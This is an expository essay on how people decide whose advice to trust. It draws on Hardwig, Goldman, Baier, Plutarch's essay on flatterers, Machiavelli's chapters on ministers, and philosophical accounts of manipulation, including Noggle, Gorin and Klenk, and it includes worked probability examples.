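# Deciding whose advice to trust, and why advisers do not divide neatly into manipulators and guides

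## Choosing an adviser when you cannot check the advice

An adviser recommends a belief or an action to someone else, who makes the final decision. Doctors, mechanics, financial planners, priests and friends all give advice, and now chatbots do too. People mostly seek advice on matters they cannot judge for themselves, which makes it hard for them to tell good advice from bad. They judge the adviser instead, usually with little information about what the adviser knows or wants. This problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, but economists and psychologists have studied it too.

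How useful it is to sort advisers into manipulators and guides depends on the evidence available to the person seeking advice. A manipulator steers people by means that do not help them see their own reasons (philosophers disagree about what exactly this takes), while a guide helps people see their own reasons and act on them. A client may find the two hard to tell apart. Advisers can also mean well and be badly wrong, or give excellent advice while serving their own interests.

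### Depending on someone else's judgement

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and in some cases he may lack the talent. Having struggled with freshman calculus, he suspects he will never be able to grasp the evidence for relativity. Epistemic dependence means relying on another person's judgement for a belief one cannot check oneself.

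Suppose A is an expert with evidence for some proposition p, and B is a layperson without it. Hardwig claims that B can still rationally believe p if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows the subject. Because these reasons are all about A, they add nothing to the case for p. If B relies on A, who relies on someone else, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence.

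Hardwig argues that a rational layperson sometimes ought not to think for himself. He can object to what an expert says, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objection is any good. On this account, a patient who reads up on an illness and makes his own diagnosis ends up with a worse-founded belief than one who defers to a doctor. Experts also have to defer to one another. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who worked through some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of them would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. The experimenters could not have done the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

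The weak point in deferring to an expert is the layperson's grounds for trusting him. Hardwig concedes that a layperson who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks. Someone who suspects his doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. He can ask other doctors, but then he depends on them. Hardwig allows one important exception to deference, which is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to follow an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal objections carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself regardless of who made it.

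### Telling a doctor from a quack

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates offers the young Charmides a headache cure that involves a charm, and Charmides has no way to check what Socrates tells him about it. Socrates says he learned the charm from a Thracian physician, who made him swear never to treat a patient's head until the patient had first submitted his soul to the charm.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. The examiner would have to question the man about health and disease, the subjects of medicine, and judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Nobody can do that without medical knowledge, so only another doctor can expose the pretender. Socrates then imagines a society in which no false pilot, doctor or general goes undetected, but he doubts that even this would make people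 happy. Doctors would keep them healthy and pilots would keep them from drowning, but he argues that none of this would benefit anyone without a further knowledge of good and evil.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks the novice is not quite so helpless. His novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other, and has no opinions in the field that he is confident enough to use. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still favour one of them: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

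The obvious first step for a novice is to listen to the experts argue. Much of what they say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice cannot assess, so the argument can rarely convince him on its merits. He can, however, watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other never manages a reply, that is some sign that the first knows more. The sign is fragile, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses respond just as quickly and smoothly without having the knowledge.

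Counting heads among other experts looks safer, and Goldman uses a little probability theory to show when it isn't. Let H be the claim in dispute and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Once the novice has taken X's belief into account, learning that Y agrees should multiply the odds he gives to H by this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

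If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether claim H is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. If, for illustration, each expert endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a novice who starts at even odds should move to 80% confidence after hearing the first expert endorse the claim, and to 94% after hearing a second who reached the same view independently. Agreement from a thousand disciples of the first expert should leave the novice at 80%. Y's agreement can still count if Y is only partly independent, for example if Y listens to X's reasons, looks for flaws that X never considered, and finds none. But the novice needs some reason to think that Y would have caught a mistake, and people who work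 in the same field very often share their influences.

Degrees, licences and ratings by other experts are also forms of agreement among experts. Certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the certifiers themselves consider fundamental, so a credential is only as reliable as the field that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found that credentials were plentiful but expertise was very doubtful.

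An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else about the expert. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that is worse for the person they advise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show which reports were wrong, since a company may prefer to pay for studies of drugs it already expects to do well, but it is a good reason to ask who paid. Evidence about interests does not help an outsider choose between two experts who both have something to gain. It also fails when a whole field shares a bias, because the outsider will probably not notice the bias, and the agreement among the field's members will mislead them too.

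Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, and he uses them to reply to Plato. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction, made in 2000, of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Repairs can be checked in a similar way. A person who has no idea how to fix an air conditioner, or a sick body, can often see that it works again after treatment, and sooner than it would have if left alone. Where there are thousands of possible remedies, a run of successes is unlikely to be luck. So someone who is not a doctor can identify one by seeing whether the patients get better. Experts identified in this way can then vouch for others, which gives people better reason to trust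 credentials and head counts.

A novice cannot always check an adviser's track record. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and much advice never produces a visible result. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and argues that when expert testimony conflicts, assessing the experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. That worry is much more serious when the track record cannot be checked than when someone is hiring a plumber with forty satisfied neighbours.

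### Knowing the subject and meaning well

Most of Goldman's list concerns what the adviser knows. But an adviser who knows a subject thoroughly can still use that knowledge against the client, so the client also has to judge whether the adviser is trustworthy.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier separates trust from mere reliance. Trusting someone means relying on them in a way that leaves one open to betrayal, and not only to disappointment. She imagines a local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned food on its shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may rely on new guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him careful. They can do this without trusting anyone, because they no longer count on other people's good will. She also gives the example of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours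 used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Baier's full phrase was "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later philosophers for dropping the second half and treating every breach of trust as a betrayal. The second half is worth keeping for advice, because an adviser who meant well but was careless has let the client down, while one who lied has betrayed them.

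Philosophers disagree about whether trust depends on good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the main objections, among them that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view, which replaces Baier's good will with commitment. If a colleague always happens to bring too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are only relying on the colleague. If the two of you have planned to eat together, you can fairly expect an apology when the food fails to appear. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, draws a related distinction between expecting that someone will do a thing and expecting it of them. A woman may expect that her partner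 will wash the dishes because he usually does when she works late, even though it is her turn. On another night she may expect it of him because it is his turn, even though she knows he often forgets. Baier's account fits friends, but Hawley's seems to fit paid professionals better, because they owe their clients honest work whether or not they are fond of them.

Researchers on organisations have asked what makes one person willing to trust another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one may be unable to monitor or control. The paper also argues that trust requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that gives employees no reason to take a risk on him. The model traces trust to perceived ability, benevolence and integrity.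 Psych Safety's web summary, which has the same title as the paper, describes ability as competence in a specific domain, benevolence as the truster's belief that the other person wants to do them good, and integrity as keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Advisers often have some of competence, integrity and goodwill without the others. A loving uncle may have terrible ideas about pensions. A surgeon may be superb but not much interested in the patient, and many patients will accept that, particularly if the surgeon is scrupulous about saying when an operation is unnecessary. Between strangers, integrity can largely substitute for goodwill. Neither makes up for incompetence, and people fear swindlers because they are competent but lack both.

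A person can be trustworthy about some things and not others. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of something the parents never entrusted to him. Kaj Sotala, in *Don't trust people, trust their components* (2014), describes how he stopped ranking people on a single scale of reliability after some near the top failed badly on particular things. Sotala argues that behaviour depends on circumstances as well as character, so a long record of kept promises may reflect only that the circumstances never changed. He quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust Alice to return a $10 loan but not a $10,000 one, and Bob to return the $10,000 but not to babysit an infant. Likewise,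 a doctor who has been right about a patient's heart for twenty years is not therefore a reliable adviser on the patient's savings.

### Two ways to be wrong

Thomas Simpson argues in *Trust* (2023) that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. People can fail at this by trusting an adviser they should not have followed (misplaced trust) or by rejecting one they should have followed (misplaced distrust). Misplaced distrust is easy to miss because people who reject good advice seldom learn what it would have been worth, but the loss can be large. Simpson calls trust an "agency multiplier", since people who rely well on others get far more done than they could alone, and those who refuse sound help give up that gain.

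Even good warning signs do not eliminate the problem. Suppose a town has 100 advisers, of whom 80 are sound, meaning that their advice is worth following, and 20 are not. One warning sign is pressing the client to decide the same day, which 15 of the 20 unsound advisers do, along with 20 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the warning sign | 20 | 15 | 35 |
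| Does not show it | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An unsound adviser is three times as likely as a sound one to show the sign (75% against 25%), so the sign is evidence of unsoundness. Even so, 20 of the 35 advisers who show it (57%) are sound, because sound advisers outnumber unsound ones 80 to 20. Rejecting everyone who shows the sign, rather than trusting all 100 advisers, cuts the number of unsound advisers a client trusts from 20 to 5, but it also turns away 20 sound ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm comes from trusting an unsound adviser compared with rejecting a sound one.

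### When to follow

The comparison takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability that the adviser is sound (economists' models of reputation work with a similar quantity, the chance that the adviser is on the listener's side). Let G be what the client gains by following a sound adviser, and L what the client loses by following an unsound one, both measured against leaving things as they are. Following the advice is then worth, on average,

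pG − (1 − p)L

and ignoring it is worth nothing. Following comes out ahead when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

For any of the 35 advisers who show the warning sign, p is 57%. If such an adviser recommends a small household repair, where good advice would save the client $100 and bad advice would waste $50, the threshold is 50/150, or 33%. The client should follow the advice, which would gain them about $36 on average. If the same adviser recommends moving the client's savings, where good advice would earn an extra $5,000 and bad advice would lose $40,000, the threshold is 40,000/45,000, or 89%. The client should refuse, because following the advice would lose them about $14,300 on average. For an adviser without the warning sign, p is 60/65, or 92%, which is just above that threshold.

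So it can be right to turn down an adviser who is probably sound. More than half of the clients who refuse in the savings case will have rejected a sound adviser, but they still chose well given the information they had.

Larger stakes do not change the threshold if the possible gain and loss grow in proportion. If the amounts in the repair example were a hundred times larger, with $10,000 to save and $5,000 to waste, the threshold would still be 33%. The threshold rises when the loss grows faster than the gain, which tends to happen when a decision is hard to reverse or takes most of what a person has.

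If the client's best alternative to following the advice is worth V, which may be positive or negative, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(G + L). A second opinion that is easy to get raises the threshold. In a case from Dormandy, someone dangling from a cliff can only hope that a bitter enemy will pull them up. Their alternative is as bad as the worst the enemy can do, so V equals −L and the threshold drops to zero, which means that any chance of help is enough reason to rely on the enemy.

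The formula applies to following advice, which requires less than trusting the person who gives it. The person on the cliff may not trust the enemy at all. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, whom Mayer and colleagues quote, defined trust as thinking a person is likely enough to act helpfully that cooperation is worth considering, and L/(G + L) is the probability that counts as likely enough. Mayer and colleagues object that people cooperate without trust whenever something else, such as the threat of punishment, makes the other side behave well. A client might follow a broker's advice only because the broker fears a lawsuit, and that is a good enough reason as long as the fear lasts.

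The savings example also assumed that p stays at 57% for every question, which is generous to an adviser who may know a lot about boilers but little about bonds. A larger sum can change how the adviser behaves as well as how much the client stands to lose. Alice's $10,000 loan is riskier than her $10 loan partly because losing the money would hurt the lender more, and partly because Alice would have a much stronger reason to keep it.

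## Plutarch on telling a flatterer from a friend

Rich and powerful people attract more bad advice than most people do, and lose more by it. The Greek essayist Plutarch, who died around AD 120, addressed *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*) to one such person, his friend Philopappus. Philopappus was a descendant of the kings of Commagene and a patron of art and literature. Frank Cole Babbitt, whose English translation came out in 1927, remarks that Philopappus may well have needed the warning.

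Flatterers gather around power and leave when it goes. A reversal of fortune would therefore expose them, but Plutarch thinks that waiting for one is like learning about poisons by tasting them. He says a friend, like a coin, should be tested before he is needed. Because flatterers gather around the powerful, passing a test is also less reassuring there. In the town of 100 advisers, only 8% of those without the warning sign were unsound. At a court where half the advisers are unsound, 25% of those without the same sign would be.

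Plutarch worries little about obvious hangers-on like Melanthius, who lived off the tyrant Alexander of Pherae. When people asked Melanthius how Alexander had died, he answered that the blow went through Alexander's ribs and into his own belly. The flatterer Plutarch considers dangerous is usually sober and busy, wants to be in on every secret, and never admits to flattering.

Avoiding pleasant people is not enough either, because friends are pleasant too, and their praise makes their later criticism easier to take. Plutarch compares telling flatterers from friends to cleaning wheat mixed with wild seeds of the same size. A fine sieve keeps the seeds in with the wheat, which is like trusting a flatterer. A coarse one lets the wheat fall through with the seeds, which is like distrusting a friend. Plutarch worries about both mistakes.

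For Plutarch, the real difference between a flatterer and a friend is their purpose. He compares them to perfume and medicine, which may smell equally sweet, though perfume has no other use. A flatterer will do anything to be agreeable, while a friend does what he ought to, which is sometimes agreeable and sometimes not. Since nobody can see a purpose directly, Plutarch tests for its effects.

### Constancy, agreement and impulse

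Plutarch first asks whether a person's tastes and way of life stay the same in different company. A flatterer hunts with a huntsman. With a studious young man he grows a long beard and talks endlessly about Plato's numbers, then shaves it off when he meets a rich drinker. While the Syracusan ruler Dionysius was mad about philosophy, so many people drew geometrical diagrams that dust filled the palace. When he went back to wine and women, everyone else lost interest too. Plato, however, behaved the same way in Syracuse as in his Academy in Athens.

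A flatterer can pass Plutarch's test of consistency by sticking to one patron. If the patron's tastes are steady, the flatterer's will look steady too. The test can also make real friends look like flatterers, because people who spend a lot of time together grow alike. Plato's companions picked up his stoop, and Aristotle's companions picked up his lisp. In *Discourse and Truth*, a series of lectures on frank speech, Foucault (1983) finds a second test in Plutarch's essay, which is whether a person lives as he talks. In Plato's *Laches*, a general is willing to hear Socrates on courage because he has seen him act bravely in battle. Such conduct is harder to fake than appearance, but only someone who has seen the person in battle can judge it.

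Plutarch's next test is to express opposite opinions and see whether the other man agrees with both. If his patron criticises an acquaintance, a flatterer will say he took a dislike to the man long ago. If the patron praises the same acquaintance on another day, the flatterer will be delighted for him. If the patron plans to retire, the flatterer says they should both have done it sooner, and if the patron returns to politics, he calls a quiet life inglorious. Plutarch writes that he doesn't need a friend who nods whenever he nods, because his shadow does that better. Some flatterers ask for corrections to their own writing, and Plutarch suggests giving them senseless ones to see whether they accept them all.

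Once flatterers know about the trick, they can object now and then. Suppose that 90% of flatterers applaud a silly suggestion and 10% of friends do. In a circle with equal numbers of each, anyone who applauds is 90% likely to be a flatterer. If the flatterers learn about the trick and only 10% of them still applaud, applause is no evidence either way. The trick also fails if the patron gives good reasons for changing his mind, since a sensible friend might find them convincing, so it works best when the change is arbitrary.

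The third test is which of the listener's impulses the advice supports. Plutarch divides the soul into a rational side that loves truth and an irrational, emotional side. A friend speaks for the rational side, while a flatterer encourages the emotional one, telling an angry man to punish and a frightened man to run. Strong emotion makes this hard to notice, so Plutarch recommends watching for it in smaller matters. When a man who fears he has overeaten hesitates to bathe or eat more, a friend tells him to be careful, but a flatterer drags him to the baths and has him order a new dish.

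This test comes closest of all the tests to separating manipulators from guides, because it depends on whether the adviser is helping the listener reason. It is also hard to apply. In another of Plutarch's examples, a man has promised a friend money and wants to back out, and the flatterer reminds him how many people he has to feed. In some households that would be a good argument. The man can see something wrong with it only if he knows he is looking for an excuse.

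A skilled flatterer is harder to tell from a friend because he describes vices as virtues. He calls extravagance generosity, cowardice self-preservation and stinginess thrift, so advice that encourages a vice sounds like an appeal to the listener's better side.

### Counterfeit frankness

Flatterers have every reason to avoid honest criticism, but they imitate it because they know that people see frankness as a mark of friendship. Criticism alone therefore does not distinguish a friend from a flatterer. Plutarch calls this imitation their most unprincipled trick, and compares it to the way cooks add something bitter to keep a sweet dish from cloying.

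Plutarch's fourth test is which faults the adviser criticises. A flatterer will make a scene about a man's badly placed furniture, his haircut or his neglected dog, but keep quiet when the man neglects his children, insults his wife and squanders his money. Plutarch compares this to a surgeon using his lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient who has tumours. One of the Ptolemies, the kings of Egypt, liked to think of himself as a scholar. His flatterers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them objected to his cruelty.

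Some criticism is praise in disguise. A man once announced in the Roman Senate that he would tell the emperor Tiberius what everyone held against him but nobody dared say. He then accused Tiberius of neglecting himself and wearing himself out for his people. The orator Cassius Severus remarked that such frankness would be the death of the man.

A more harmful version accuses people of the opposite of their real fault. Himerius told one of the stingiest rich men in Athens that he was a careless spendthrift who would starve along with his children. Mark Antony's friends saw that he was infatuated with Cleopatra and scolded him for being cold to her. Antony enjoyed this more than praise, and it drew him further into the affair.

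A miser who knows he is a miser will not be fooled by Himerius, but he also has the least need of someone to tell him what he is. The test works least well for people who don't see their own faults, and they are the ones who most need it.

### The listener's self-love

Plutarch begins the essay with this difficulty. Because people love themselves, they judge themselves badly, and each person is his own first and greatest flatterer. An outside flatterer only has to confirm what they already believe about themselves. He works against the maxim "Know thyself" by keeping people ignorant of their own good and bad qualities, and that ignorance protects him from the third and fourth tests.

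Foucault adds that self-love makes people uninterested in recognising a truth-teller. The tests depend on wanting to know the answer, so a ruler who enjoys his courtiers may never use them. He may even suspect the wrong man. Dion fell out of favour with Dionysius for showing that the ruler's conduct distressed him. Plutarch therefore also advises friends to choose their moment and keep their own grievances out of their criticism, because harsh or badly timed criticism drives people towards flatterers.

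The physician Galen, writing in the following century, also thought self-love blinds people to their faults. As Foucault reads him, the best critic is a stranger rather than a friend, someone who neither loves nor hates you and is at least as rich as you are, so he has no reason to court you. Galen still advises testing him, and being suspicious if he congratulates you. But a stranger has to get to know you first, and an enemy may know your faults better. Leão, in *Plutarch's How to Profit by One's Enemies*, compares the essay with another of Plutarch's, in which having an enemy keeps a person alert to his own conduct. A flatterer instead gives him a false peace. An enemy has no reason to be fair, but he is unlikely to spend his time criticizing trivial things like the furniture.

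Plutarch thinks the difference shows most clearly in how the person treats one's other friends, a test that also takes less self-knowledge. A real friend is glad to see them, while a flatterer tries to drive them away. Plutarch compares him to a painter who had painted cockerels badly and told his servant to chase real ones away from the canvas. If the flatterer can't get rid of the other friends, he defers to them in public and slanders them in private. The listener may never recognize the slander, but he can at least notice that he has fewer people to ask for advice than he used to.

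### Machiavelli's ministers

Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* soon after losing his post in the Florentine government in 1512, and in it he says much less than Plutarch about how to judge an adviser. In chapter 22 he gives a single test, which he says never fails. If a minister thinks more of his own interests than of the prince's, and seeks his own profit in everything, he will never be a good minister and the prince can never trust him.

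It is unclear how the prince is supposed to see this. A minister seeking his own profit will take care to look devoted. Plutarch's flatterer would do this well, and a loyal fool would seem devoted without pretending. In *Machiavellian Advisors*, a close reading of the two chapters, Patapan points out that by this stage Machiavelli has silently stopped asking whether the minister's advice is good and asks only whether he is faithful.

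The more useful part of the answer explains how to keep a minister honest. The prince should give him enough honours, wealth and responsibility that he does not want more and fears any change that might take away what he has. Patapan says this kind of trust rests on matching interests and makes no appeal to virtue or a common good.

In chapter 23, Machiavelli applies similar thinking to flatterers. He says the only protection is to let people know that the truth will not offend you. But if everyone may speak bluntly to a prince, they stop respecting him. The prince should therefore choose a few wise men and allow only them to tell him the truth, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, make it plain that the more freely they speak, the better they will do, and get angry if he finds one of them holding something back. Then he should decide for himself and stick to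 it. The emperor Maximilian, by contrast, consulted nobody, and he dropped his plans when they came out and the people around him objected.

Plutarch tries to estimate how likely an adviser is to be sound, while Machiavelli tries to make soundness more likely by rewarding frankness. A prince can use Machiavelli's method without knowing his advisers' motives, but it also rewards fake frankness. A counsellor who learns that plain speaking wins promotion can criticize trivial things, such as the prince's haircut, and avoid serious faults. To reward the right man, the prince still has to tell which criticism matters.

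Machiavelli was looking for a job when he dedicated *The Prince* to Lorenzo de' Medici, whose family had taken over Florence. He assured Lorenzo that the book contained no pompous or fulsome language. Patapan observes that this assurance only makes a reader wonder how to tell praise from flattery.

### Does the prince have to be wise already?

Machiavelli claims that a prince who is not wise himself will never be well advised. If he has several counsellors, they will disagree, each thinking of his own interests, and he will be unable to reconcile them or see through them. If by luck he hands everything to one very prudent man, he will be well governed for a while, until that man takes the state from him.

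If being wise means knowing the subject, this is Socrates' difficulty about telling a doctor from a quack, applied to a prince's court, and the claim is too strong. Goldman's reply to Plato applies here too, since a prince who knows no medicine can see whether his physician's patients recover. The argument about the single adviser is about power, and it applies much less to a patient, who can leave everything to one good doctor with little risk that the doctor will take over the house.

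Chapter 22 suggests a weaker reading. Machiavelli distinguishes minds that understand things for themselves, minds that can appreciate what others have understood, and minds that can do neither. He infers that Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, must have had at least the second kind because his minister, Antonio da Venafro, was excellent. The inference is shaky because, as Patapan notes, an excellent minister might be serving a useless prince. But it is reasonable to ask a novice to have the second kind of mind, which could belong to someone who knows nothing about fortification but is good at questioning engineers.

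Plutarch's advice helps least when a novice can neither assess the arguments nor test them by experience. A prince deciding whether to go to war may hear two able counsellors make arguments he cannot assess, and he cannot repeat the war to see who was right. He can still ask which of them stands to profit. If both do, or neither does, Machiavelli's pessimism about whether an unwise prince can be well advised seems about right.

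Plutarch and Machiavelli both assume that an adviser has a settled character, which the listener can discover. Plutarch's flatterer constantly changes his behaviour but is always a flatterer. Machiavelli says much the same of the self-serving minister, though this is hard to reconcile with his remark that men always prove untrue unless constraint keeps them honest. If that remark is right, a minister's honesty depends on his circumstances, while his self-interest stays fixed.

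One of Plutarch's stories does not fit the assumption well. Euctus and Eulaeus, companions of King Perseus of Macedon, went along with everything he did while he was successful. After the Romans beat him at Pydna, they reproached him for every mistake he had made, until he stabbed them to death. Plutarch takes them for flatterers who turned on him after his defeat. But they may have seen the mistakes all along and kept quiet until they no longer had his favour to lose.

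## Ways of influencing a friend's choice, and what makes some of them manipulative

Plutarch judged an adviser partly by whether he appealed to the listener's reason or to his impulses. Philosophers now discuss a similar difference as manipulation, and they disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the dispute with an example of two friends. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X. He has tried to convince her with reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion.

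Suppose Tonya plans to leave a steady job and put her savings into a café, and Irving wants her to keep the job. The entry lists ten tactics he might try. For example, he could charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the café's risks, make her feel guilty for wanting to leave, or nag her. He could warn her that her friends will think she is a fool, or keep bringing up whatever frightens her most, such as ending up in debt like her father. He could also make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his (gaslighting), or threaten to end the friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail).

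Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, though the details matter. If Tonya were planning to open the café with money stolen from her sister, making her feel guilty might not be manipulative. It is harder to say what the tactics have in common, and why giving reasons does not belong on the list.

### Getting around reason

One common answer is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without engaging their ability to deliberate. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke. But none of Irving's tactics works like that. When he exaggerates the café's risks, for example, he is counting on Tonya to think about them.

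A looser definition treats manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This fits gaslighting well, because Tonya would probably stop doubting herself if she saw that Irving was causing the doubts. But it doesn't cover nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and the parents may give in anyway.

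If manipulation meant any influence that is not rational, it would include nagging, but also a lot that nobody minds. Photographs of car crashes may stop drivers from texting without telling them anything new. Dressing up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) uses the interview as an example of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and does not look like manipulation either.

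Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation can work even through good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, making true claims that you can easily check, and criticising other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country permanently and never tells the lie. All the advice you took from him was good, and you took it for good reasons. Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating you throughout, and that you could reasonably say so if you read the man's journal a year later.

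The argument behind the example is that manipulators care whether a reason will work on someone, not whether it is a good reason, so they will use good reasons when those work best. Gorin's other main case is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. The candidate wins by adopting popular positions on everything else and arguing for them well, then introduces environmental policies that most of her voters oppose.

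One could reply that the man's plan was manipulative but his individual pieces of advice were not, and that may be the better description. Either way, the case is a problem for anyone choosing an adviser, because two months of good, checkable advice is the kind of track record Goldman recommends looking for.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with levers for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

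This account, which other philosophers call the trickery account, explains why exaggeration is manipulative, because Irving is trying to give Tonya false beliefs. It also explains how he can manipulate her with the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. Irving does much the same if he brings up Tonya's father's debts, knowing that her father lost his money gambling.

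The ideal settings are the ones the influencer believes are ideal, even if he is mistaken. Noggle models this on lying. If Irving tells Tonya that the café's landlord is bankrupt but believes the landlord is solvent, Irving has lied, even if the landlord is in fact bankrupt. Noggle adds that a rule against manipulation would make little sense if people could not tell when they were breaking it. So the same technique can be manipulative or not, depending on the influencer's aim. Describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves.

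Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle to explain. Suppose Irving really will end the friendship if Tonya opens the café. Then she believes something true and relevant to her decision, and her distress is appropriate. In a similar example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a man who cooks terribly tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. He wants her to eat, and he does not need her to be mistaken about anything.

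In more recent work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Noggle answers that people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That seems right about someone worn down by nagging. But Tonya might correctly judge that Irving's friendship matters more to her than a café. Giving in would then not be a mistake, even though Irving would still have blackmailed her.

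Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure. Rational persuasion applies no pressure, coercion applies the most, and manipulation falls in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who is not convinced he should take a drug, but takes it because his doctor has made it clear that refusing will upset her. Irving's threat to end the friendship fits this account easily, as do nagging and peer pressure.

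Calm deception does not fit the view that manipulation is pressure. If Irving quietly tells Tonya that nine in ten cafés close within a year, knowing the figure is false, he puts no pressure on her. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Several have defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers most of Irving's list, but it does not explain why two such different things should both be called manipulation.

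### Indifference to reasons

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by a method that was not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it helps that person recognise her reasons for doing something and act on them. It can work through feelings as well as arguments. Klenk used to call manipulators "careless" but switched to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

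On this view, emotional blackmail and false statistics are both manipulative because Irving picked them for their effectiveness. The view also covers Gorin's candidate, who gave good arguments but chose them to win votes. It does not require manipulators to know what they are doing. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend that.

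The main weakness of Klenk's view is that it counts too much as manipulation. Parents who want a small child to put his coat on can count as manipulating him, as can lovers and friends who are joking around. Klenk accepts this and replies that such manipulation is often harmless. But the reply fits badly with his own job interview example. A candidate usually dresses up to make a good impression, not to reveal a reason for hiring him, so by Klenk's definition he seems to be a manipulator after all. Klenk acknowledges a similar difficulty with AI systems, saying that avoiding too broad a classification remains a key challenge.

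None of these accounts fits every case. Klenk's question is probably the most useful starting point for someone taking advice, because it concerns how the adviser chose his method, not whether he is kind or right.

### Four versions of Irving

Tonya might want to know whether Irving means well, whether his method helps her see her own reasons, and whether she would be better off keeping her job. The answers can vary independently, as four versions of Irving show.

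| Irving | Means well? | Helps her see her reasons? | Right about the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning but manipulative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-interested but open | No, he wants her rent | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere but wrong | Yes | Tries to, but fails | No |
| Mixed | Partly | Sometimes | Yes |

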